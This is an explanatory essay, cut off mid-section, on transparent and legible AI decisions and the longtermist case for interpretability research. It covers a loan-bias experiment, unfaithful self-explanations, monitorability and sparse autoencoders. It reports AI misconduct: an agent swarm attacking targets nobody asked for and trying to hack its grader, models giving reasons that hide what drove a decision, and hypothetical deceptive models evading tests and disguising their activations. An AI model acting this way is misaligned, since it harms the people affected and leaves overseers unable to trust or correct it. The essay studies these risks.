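# Research on transparent and legible AI decisions as a priority for the long-term future

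## What makes an AI decision transparent, legible and aligned

Research on transparent and legible AI decisions aims to let people see how an AI system reaches a decision, understand what they see, and check it against human values. The decisions range from whether a bank approves a loan to which steps an AI agent takes while working alone on a company's computers. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, gives some everyday reasons for wanting this. A defendant whose case depends partly on a computer's assessment may have a right to an explanation. A regulator could tie a developer's liability to what the developer could reasonably have foreseen, and inspection might catch a system that deceives people.

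Some people also rank this research near the top because they accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They give great weight to people who may live centuries or millennia from now, and they judge present projects largely by their effect on those people.

### From text to decision

Most of the systems at issue are language models or are built around one. A language model takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two components of these layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "applicant" can be influenced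 by an income figure several lines earlier. Multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position separately. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token it could produce next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again.

When a bank pastes a loan application into a model and asks for a one-word verdict, the decision depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "approve" or "reject".

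No engineer writes the rule that separates the two. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. During the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. If the finished model follows a rule that a high ratio of debt to income counts against an applicant, that rule is spread across the weights without a label. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that Claude models learn in training as "inscrutable" to the company that trained them.

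Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or a reward model, which is an auxiliary network that scores responses for desirable behaviour. Developers use this stage to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach models to reason at length. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, text for its own use, before it acts or answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that this kind of training mainly rewards correct final answers. It therefore reinforces chains of thought that help the model reach those answers, even if a person couldn't follow them or they omit something that influenced the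 answer.

### One loan decision, four properties

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. To test whether a factor mattered, they had another AI model rewrite each application in two versions, one emphasizing the factor and one downplaying or removing it. They counted the pairs in which the verdict flipped. A factor counted as a hidden influence if the verdict flipped significantly more often in one direction than the other and the written reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

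In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved one and rejected the other. In its reasoning, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, but judged that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. It didn't give religion as a reason in either case. One pair could be noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Across the full set, though, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net shift of roughly ninety decisions in 2,500. In pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

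The applications were artificial, and the rewriting sometimes produced unlikely people (here, a Hispanic-coded name with a Hindu affiliation). These quirks could affect which group the model seems to favour, but they do less to explain why the model interpreted the same financial details in opposite ways, without mentioning the changed sentence either time.

This one decision is enough to tell apart four properties that people often run together.

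**Transparency** is the degree to which the process behind an AI decision is open to inspection, whether or not anyone can understand it. If the bank ran the model on its own machines and gave an auditor every activation, the decision would be almost completely transparent. But the auditor would have a vast file of unlabelled numbers and no stated reason, and could not tell whether religion had affected the decision.

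**Legibility** is how well a person, or a weaker AI that works for people, can understand and check what they inspect. The paragraph about debt and income is legible because any loan clerk could follow it and check the ratio. It would be just as legible if the bank let nobody inspect the model, or if the explanation were false.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a stated reason or chain of thought reflects what actually produced the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes it from plausibility, since a persuasive account can still miss the computation that mattered. The debt-to-income paragraph is plausible but, as far as the paired tests can show, unfaithful. A stated reason can also be faithful but inaccessible. A model might correctly record that religion was the deciding factor, but in a shorthand that nobody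 can decode and in a file that the bank keeps sealed. The scoring scheme in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction. A chain of thought that the reader finds wholly illegible can still get full marks for coverage, meaning that it contains all the reasoning the answer needed.

**Monitorability** is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the word for whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor. The loan experiment is an example of monitorability without transparency or faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues never looked inside a model, and the stated reasons were misleading, but by counting verdicts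 they found that religion was affecting decisions. Monitorability still requires some legibility, because the overseer has to understand some evidence, which in this case was the count of verdicts.

Monitorability also depends on how capable the monitor is and what it can read. A monitor is a person or program, often another AI model, that reads a system's actions, text or activations and flags problems. A bank could have faithful, readable reasons for every loan and still miss the pattern if its monitor were too slow or too weak to compare them. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

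### What a checkable decision requires

Someone who wants to check a decision, and has more than trust to go on, needs four things:

1. access to the process;
2. a faithful record of it;
3. a record that the overseer can understand;
4. a stated standard of value to judge it by.

This division is the report's own, and other writers divide the subject differently. *ReFIne* (2025), a framework for training reasoning models, uses interpretability, faithfulness and reliability as its criteria. Interpretability means a clear, well-organised written trace, and reliability means that the model estimates well how likely its answer is to be correct. These criteria assume that the reader already has the trace, so they don't cover access. They also apply to answers that are correct or incorrect, so they don't address whose values a decision should serve.

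**Access.** *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages that AI systems send one another. Activations are the subject of interpretability in its more usual sense, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as dishonesty, from activations. The other three are easier to read, but overseers could more easily lose access to them. For example, if a model did its multi-step reasoning in activations without writing any of it down, which researchers call latent reasoning, overseers could not follow that reasoning in its chain of thought.

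Researchers also differ in how much of a model's reasoning they can see. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind could score the internal chains of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Roytburg and colleagues, at a university, excluded GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash from their study because the companies give outsiders only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may be easy to read, but someone has to confirm that it matches the original.

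**A faithful record.** Nobody can measure faithfulness directly. Emmons and colleagues note that this would require comparing the record with a perfect reading of the model's internal computation, and a researcher who had that reading would have little need for the record. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests, such as the paired loan applications. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

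**A record the overseer can understand.** Whether a record is understandable depends on who reads it, and researchers have not agreed on which reader to use. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a person with the same language abilities as the user could follow the chain of thought. They had a Gemini model grade chains from 0 to 4, using only hard problems that the model under study had solved. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a weaker model can make use of the text. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each chain of thought and averaged how often the small models reached the right answer.

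The two measures gave conflicting results for the same model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 99.7% of the possible marks for legibility and 96.7% for coverage on the first measure. On the second it ranked eleventh of twelve, although it was the most accurate at solving the problems itself. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the problem sets only partly overlapped and a rank doesn't show how far apart the models were. Still, a text can be easy for a person to follow but skip steps that a small model needs. This matters because cheaper, weaker models will do much of the reading on people's behalf. An accurate model can also be useful to small ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness to the small models, and the overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only weakly negative.

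**A stated standard of value.** A decision is aligned, in the plainest sense, when it fits the values that the people responsible have set for it. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Without a stated standard, an auditor can describe a decision in full and still have no grounds to pass or fail it. A complete and readable account of the loan decision would establish that religion shifted it, but not whether it should have. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to a later audit to judge whether a given shift is wrong. A lender committed to ignoring religion would call the 3.7-point shift a fault. A lender that wanted to offset past exclusion of minority faiths might defend it, and would then have to state that aim openly.

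### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The loan experiment shows from outside the model that a stated reason left something out. In a much simpler case, Lindsey and colleagues also looked inside. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. They used a more readable stand-in for the model and analysed its computation in terms of features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise. Connected features that together carry out a step of the computation form a circuit.

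The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. A feature that responds to a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That second feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and indicates that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two results to produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

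The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it does not match the circuit. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer exchange and found the same features active, so a change of method between the two prompts does not explain the mismatch.

Set beside the loan, the sum looks like this:

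| Requirement | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36 + 59 | Claude Sonnet 4, the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the process | Met for Anthropic's researchers, who could study the activations | Limited to inputs, verdicts and written reasoning |
| Faithful record | Fails: the model describes carrying the 1 | Fails: the reasoning omits religion |
| Record the overseer can understand | Met: a schoolchild could follow it | Met: a clerk could follow it |
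| Stated standard | Arithmetic, which the answer satisfies | None set; left to an auditor |

The second requirement fails in both columns. This does no harm in the sum, because anyone can add 36 and 59. But a loan officer has no known correct answer to check a decision against, so a reviewer has to rely mostly on the stated reason.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating its training text, in which people had described their own methods. Its own method came from the adjustment of its weights, which left it with whatever worked. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method, so the mismatch does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

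The traced circuit comes from a stand-in for the model, so it may not match how the model itself works, but one experiment supports it. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also becomes active when the model predicts the year in a certain journal citation, where the same sum happens to determine the last digit. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature does the adding. However, the method is far from routine. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of work.

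The example also applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. The model answered in one word and explained itself afterwards, so the explanation did not help produce the 95. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and Emmons and colleagues argue that on hard enough problems the model cannot reach the answer without it. Anthropic also found that a model's written reasoning was faithful when a problem required the square root of 0.64. Features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active inside the model.

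## Why longtermists give this research priority

A bank that finds religion shifting its loan decisions can retrain the model and reopen the rejected applications. Longtermists worry about AI decisions that nobody could undo, so they want people to be able to inspect a system before it is in a position to make them. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction, or fix bad values in place for a very long time.
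2. Training can give a system deceptive aims, meaning aims that it hides from the people overseeing it.
3. A deceptive system can pass behavioural tests.
4. Inspecting its reasoning could reveal what its behaviour hides.
5. Researchers must develop the means of inspection before companies deploy such systems.

If all five claims hold, better inspection could prevent a permanent loss, and research done now is worth more than research done later. People disagree most sharply about whether AI systems are likely to have deceptive aims and whether inspection would detect them.

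### Extinction and lock-in

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define "prepotent" AI as technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could then stop, even if all of them agreed that they should. They write that a system might be prepotent if it could outdo all the world's scientists and engineers combined, copy itself and consume resources faster than people could respond, or manipulate nations into handing over control of their resources. A system could do one of these without being cleverer than people at everything, just as a virus can kill its host without being more intelligent than the host.

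The argument that unstoppable change would lead to human extinction depends on how narrow the conditions for human survival are. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore kill people unless someone deliberately kept the changes within survivable limits.

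Critch and Krueger deal only with extinction. A similar argument supports the other half of the premise, which longtermists call lock-in. If nobody can stop a system, the values that guide it stay in force whether or not later generations share them.

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is uncertain. Critch and Krueger say they aren't arguing that one is likely, and they ask why anyone would build prepotent AI when less powerful systems could do so much good. They cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out "extremely bad", for example by causing human extinction. Longtermists think 5% is more than enough to act on, because the loss would include every later generation. People who give less weight to distant generations, or who think researchers have no basis for such estimates, will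 find this argument less persuasive.

### Would training produce hidden aims?

Developers can directly reward a model's behaviour but not its aims, so a model that shares their values could earn the same reward as one that only acts as if it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, applies this point to the most common method, which trains models on people's preferences between answers. The method improves surface behaviour but gives little insight into whether a model has adopted the desired values or learned to imitate them.

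In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so the systems could develop an ability to deceive and an inclination to seek power that nobody programmed in. He concedes that nobody had found solid evidence of either in real-world conditions. Models had lied in experiments, but only after somewhat artificial training. The remaining arguments were theoretical. Some people find them compelling and others laughable, and Amodei says he can sympathise with both reactions.

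He attributes the lack of evidence to opacity, since nobody can detect deceptive reasoning in a model without seeing how it reasons. He may be right, but this explanation makes the premise very hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any sceptic who points to the missing evidence by saying that better tools would have found it.

A stronger version of the premise is that advanced AI would pursue one narrow goal above all else. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* calls this a "hidden assumption" of some pessimists. A commenter on the response *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that it is a conclusion pessimists have argued for carefully. The case for legibility research doesn't depend much on who is right, because a system with several muddled aims could still hide one of them.

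A real incident had occurred by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the grader scoring them. He fears that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. The incident is good evidence that ordinary development can produce aims nobody intended, but weaker evidence that AIs can conceal such aims over the long term, since the agents' conduct revealed theirs.

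### The limits of behavioural tests and of inspection

Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on them. The loan experiment did uncover a hidden influence by examining only the model's verdicts, but nothing suggests that the model was trying to conceal the pattern. A model that recognised the test could judge each pair of applications evenly, then return to its usual pattern with real customers.

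The fourth premise rests on the hope that it would be harder for a model to disguise its internal computation than its answers. Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with more ordinary flaws. Anthropic tried a small version of this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that a model has learned to conceal.

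*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* presents the most direct challenge. It accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argues that interpretability has equally deep ones. Networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and the best tools for separating them introduce errors. These problems prevent very confident conclusions even if no model ever tries to obscure its thoughts. The essay still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

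Murphy (2022), in *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century*, argues that interpretability is one of the best activities for longtermists who want to make AI safe, but also lists reasons it might fall short. A lie detector that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough if the remaining 1% includes a system capable of taking over. An advanced system might deliberately alter its internal activity to confuse anyone reading it. Murphy also cites a 2022 mathematical result showing that, for certain kinds of network, someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the network.

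### The race against capability

Amodei describes the situation in 2025 as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He writes that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable for humanity not to understand how they work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He doesn't define "reliably", and a method that detects most problems could still miss the rare ones that longtermists fear most.

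He would "bet strongly" that the full version, a dependable scan of even very advanced models, will be achieved within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. By his estimates, the systems that most need the scan could arrive three to nine years before it is ready.

To narrow the gap, he proposed that more researchers join the field and that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He also proposed export controls on chips, which could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China. They could use some of that lead to work on interpretability, though even the whole lead would cover only part of the gap.

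In 2026 Amodei became more worried about the speed of AI itself. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood excerpts, he writes that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its own successors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he contrasts the speed of AI with the speed of political institutions. He writes that within four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

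By September Amodei was arguing that companies should slow down. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying them to running experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This complicates the fifth premise, because research can be done too early, on the wrong systems, as well as too late to help.

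In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. In 2025 he mainly wanted interpretability research to speed up. Now he also wants capabilities to advance more slowly, so that interpretability has more time to catch up.

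Some longtermists doubt that the work has to happen now, because the first AI systems able to do useful safety research might be harmless tools that only write text. Such tools could soon redo whatever today's researchers achieve, so present work would make little difference. Other longtermists answer that an AI doing safety research would be among the most dangerous to trust, since its mistakes or tricks could end up in the design of later systems.

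### The case without deception

Unlike the argument so far, Critch and Krueger's reason to care about legibility does not depend on deceptive aims. They treat any use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a system. They regard three human abilities as "integral" to successful delegation. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail.

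Understanding an AI system matters because it lets people predict how the system will respond to an instruction before they deploy it. This is just as useful when the system is honest but has misunderstood what its users want. For example, a loan model could, without any deception, apply a rule that its bank would never have approved.

Critch and Krueger describe five ways people might deploy an AI that humanity could not survive. Better understanding of AI systems is directly relevant to two of them, in which the developers fail to recognise how powerful their system is or that it is misaligned. In a third, several groups each contribute a piece and no one group is responsible for the dangerous whole. The other two are deployment without the developers' permission and deployment by developers who know the danger and go ahead anyway. Either could happen even if the developers understood their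 system perfectly.

Critch and Krueger list transparency and explainability first among the 29 research directions they examine, but they explicitly decline to rank them. Their work supports the claim that people need to comprehend the AI they delegate to, though it doesn't show that research on comprehension should come before research on instruction or control.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

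In 2021 some longtermists made the bolder claims that transparency is necessary to rule out hidden misbehaviour and that a good enough form of it would be sufficient for safety. They used "transparency" to mean understanding exactly how a system works inside, which includes legibility as well as access.

The argument that researchers need to look inside AI systems works by elimination. Developers can train a system on deliberately difficult cases, but they cannot know that they have thought of every case. They can try to verify its behaviour mathematically, but this would require characterising all its possible inputs, which looks hopeless for a system that accepts almost any text. That leaves examining the system's internal workings. Proponents acknowledged that this was not a proof, since someone might think of another method.

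Murphy also cites a 2020 review in which Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, all of which relied on tools for looking inside the model. Murphy thinks the hardest part of the problem is ensuring that a trained model really pursues the objective its developers trained it on, and judges that none of the eleven could do this with any confidence using the technology of the time. The review suggests that safe advanced AI needs these tools, but it covers only what researchers had thought of by 2020, and one good proposal that didn't need them would disprove the claim.

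Those who argue that transparency would be sufficient imagine that people could read everything a network knows from its weights. They could then watch a model during training and discard it before it acquired a dangerous ability. If an AI for running a paperclip factory turned out to be learning about biological weapons, the owners would never switch it on.

Nobody has anything close to such a tool, as the idea's proponents acknowledged. Even with one, a model that knew nothing about weapons when people inspected it might later work out a dangerous plan from harmless pieces of knowledge. The most serious objection is that if a careful company finds deception and shelves its model, a careless one could still deploy something similar. The finding helps only if others stop because of it or if it gives developers time to find a fix. Murphy also writes that interpretability must always accompany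 some other method for making AI safe.

The weaker claim is that the research is useful. *How interpretability can be impactful* distinguishes comprehensive tools, which evaluate properties of a full model, from partial tools, which evaluate only part of one. Ruling out all hidden misbehaviour requires comprehensive tools, but a partial tool can still be useful if it catches some deceptive models that would otherwise go undetected. Amodei relies on this weaker claim when he writes that the race is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

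### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much a partial tool could add. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being deceptive. Deceptive models pass a behavioural test 90% of the time and honest ones 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is deceptive after it passes is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.09 / 0.981 ≈ 9.2%.

The pass hardly changes anything, because deceptive models pass almost as often as honest ones. Now suppose that an independent internal test clears 30% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones. The same sum for 1,000 models looks like this:

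| Stage | Deceptive | Honest | Share deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the behavioural test | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |
| Also clear the internal test | 27 | 846 | 3.1% |

The internal test misses 27 deceptive models and wrongly flags about 45 honest ones. About 59% of its flags are correct. It still cuts the risk by two-thirds, because deceptive models are much less likely than honest ones to pass it.

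This result assumes that the two tests are independent, so that the internal test clears 30% of the 90 deceptive models that passed the behavioural test, just as it clears 30% of deceptive models in general. But whatever helps a model pass one test may also help it pass the other. For example, a model that recognises when people are testing it might control both its answers and its internal activity. If the internal test cleared 80% of those 90 models, 72 would remain and the share would fall only to 7.8%. If it cleared all 90, the share would rise to 9.6%, because the test would have removed only honest models.

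If the 30% figure is right for all 100 deceptive models, at most 30 of them could clear both tests, however much overlap there is, and the share would be 3.4%. The greater danger is that the 30% figure is wrong. Researchers would probably have to estimate it on deceptive models they had made themselves, which may be much easier to catch than a model that has learned to get past behavioural tests. Critch and Krueger warn of this kind of error when they write that techniques that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

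The starting estimate also matters. If the chance of deception is 1% instead of 10%, the behavioural test leaves a 0.9% chance and the internal test leaves 0.3%. The risk still falls by two-thirds, but the drop is 0.6 percentage points instead of about six. People who disagree about how often training produces deceptive aims will therefore disagree about the value of the research, even if they agree about how well the tools work.

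### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Even a useful project may deserve less money than another. Longtermists usually compare projects by scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on the problem).

Scale is the easiest reason to argue for. If every later generation is at stake, reducing the risk of losing them by 0.6 percentage points is enormously valuable. But the same is true of anything else that lowers the risk as much, including better security or slower development. Scale can therefore justify work on AI risk in general, but not prioritizing legibility over the alternatives, and some longtermists would put other work first.

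The evidence on tractability is mixed. Murphy notes that researchers can see every weight in a network and run it on any input, which early neuroscientists could never do with a brain. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found about 3% of them at best. *The Story So Far* reports that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models, and teams that mapped the same model were getting different results. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. These setbacks overlap with the period when Amodei thought the field was close to a breakthrough, so his estimate of five to ten years is better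 read as an informed bet than as a projection from steady progress.

The field is also less neglected than it was. Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) judged that mainstream machine learning was neglecting theoretical work on interpretability, such as work on what future methods could and could not do, although it was likely to be valuable in the long term. Since 2020, according to *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars have gone into interpretability. In 2025 Amodei still thought the subject received too little attention compared with new models, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it.

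He also expected Anthropic to gain commercially from interpretability in industries that need to explain their decisions, and gave mortgage lending as a case where the law requires it. Companies may therefore pay for some of this research even if they have no concern for the distant future. A lender has an obvious reason to pay for an explanation of a refused mortgage, but much less reason to pay for a test for deception that mainly protects people who have not been born. Critch and Krueger quote an argument that extinction risks are market failures, because an individual who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit.

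## The view that models should be understood in full

The hypothetical internal test that cut the risk by two-thirds still cleared 27 deceptive models. Some researchers think only a complete account of a model's mechanism could eliminate such errors. They take a trained network apart to find out what each piece does, a form of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability.

### Why a partial account might not be enough

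One discovery is enough to prove that a model contains a harmful mechanism, but ruling out such mechanisms requires a claim about everything in the model. If researchers have explained nine-tenths of a network and found nothing wrong, a harmful mechanism could still be in the remaining tenth.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that people who could list every feature in a network would have a "universal quantifier" over it, so they could make claims that begin "no feature in this model". They could also catch problems that nobody had thought to test for. A probe for dishonesty can't do that, because someone has to decide to look for dishonesty first.

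Elhage and colleagues caution that any model that knows much about the world will have features for deception, since it has to make sense of spy novels and fraud trials. An auditor therefore can't ask for a model without them. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature plays a part in certain circuits, such as the ones that determine what the model tells its users. To make that claim, researchers need a map of how features connect as well as a list of them. The map also has to hold for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training, so separate explanations that each cover one narrow kind of text may not be enough.

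*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, argues that looking only for the concepts that matter is not enough, because networks may use methods that no person would think to look for. One small network learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a search for the carrying of digits would have found nothing.

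Claude 3.5 Haiku also surprised the people who studied it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line. They also studied a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to please flawed reward models. They expected features for those flaws to be active when the flaws were relevant, but found them active in every conversation with a user.

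### More concepts than neurons

Taking a network apart neuron by neuron fails because a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and many directions share the same neurons.

Imagine a tiny loan model with two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and three concepts to keep track of: heavy debt, a religious affiliation and a steady job. Two neurons define a flat plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. But three arrows of length 1 fit if they point 120 degrees apart:

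debt = (1, 0)
religion = (−0.5, 0.87)
job = (−0.5, −0.87)

An applicant who has heavy debt and neither of the other two properties produces the activations (1, 0). To read a concept back, the network multiplies the activations by that concept's arrow, number by number, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). Debt scores 1, while religion and job each score −0.5, which becomes 0, so the network recovers the right concept even though it stores three concepts in two neurons.

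It does less well with two concepts at once. Debt and religion together produce (0.5, 0.87), the sum of their arrows, and each then scores only 0.5. All three together produce (0, 0), so the network can't distinguish an applicant with all three properties from an applicant with none.

The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found this when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

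An auditor cannot tell from a value of −0.5 on the first neuron alone whether it means religion or a steady job. Real networks have far more neurons and far more concepts sharing them. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes resolving superposition as the foundation for the longer-term aims of Anthropic's interpretability research.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes the activations x from some point in the model, and its encoder turns them into a much longer list f, with one number for each candidate feature:

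f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a set of adjustable weights and b_i an adjustable constant. Most of the values in f should come out as zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions d_i of the active features, each multiplied by its value in f, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this total as small as possible:

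‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared rebuilding error. The second is a penalty on the size of f, weighted by λ, which researchers choose. This version assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the values in f tiny and the directions very long.

The toy loan model shows why the penalty is there. Its three arrows add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged. An autoencoder could rebuild (1, 0) perfectly from f = (1, 0, 0), which means debt alone, or from f = (2, 1, 1), which means a lot of debt, some religion and some job. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first list and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the list that matches the applicant.

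The penalty also distorts the answer a little. If an autoencoder gives debt a value of 0.95 instead of the true value of 1, its error is 0.0025 and its penalty is 0.095. The total is 0.0975, slightly lower than the 0.1 it would get for the true value.

Sharkey and colleagues describe a more worrying distortion, called feature absorption. The word "elephant" should activate two features, one for words that begin with "e" and one for elephants. But an autoencoder can reduce its penalty by making the elephant feature also represent the initial "e", and the "begins with e" feature then stops responding to that word. If a deception feature had similar exceptions, an auditor relying on it would get no warning of them.

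### Thirty million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, Anthropic had shown that the method worked on a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 33,554,432 features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features responded to security flaws in code, to flattery and to lies.

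About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. If only those are counted, Anthropic had found about 1% of Amodei's billion concepts rather than 3%, though some of the inactive features may represent very rare concepts.

The labels given to features should also be treated with caution. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into a feature for lying, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

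### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't show how they work together. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's next word. They drew one for an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

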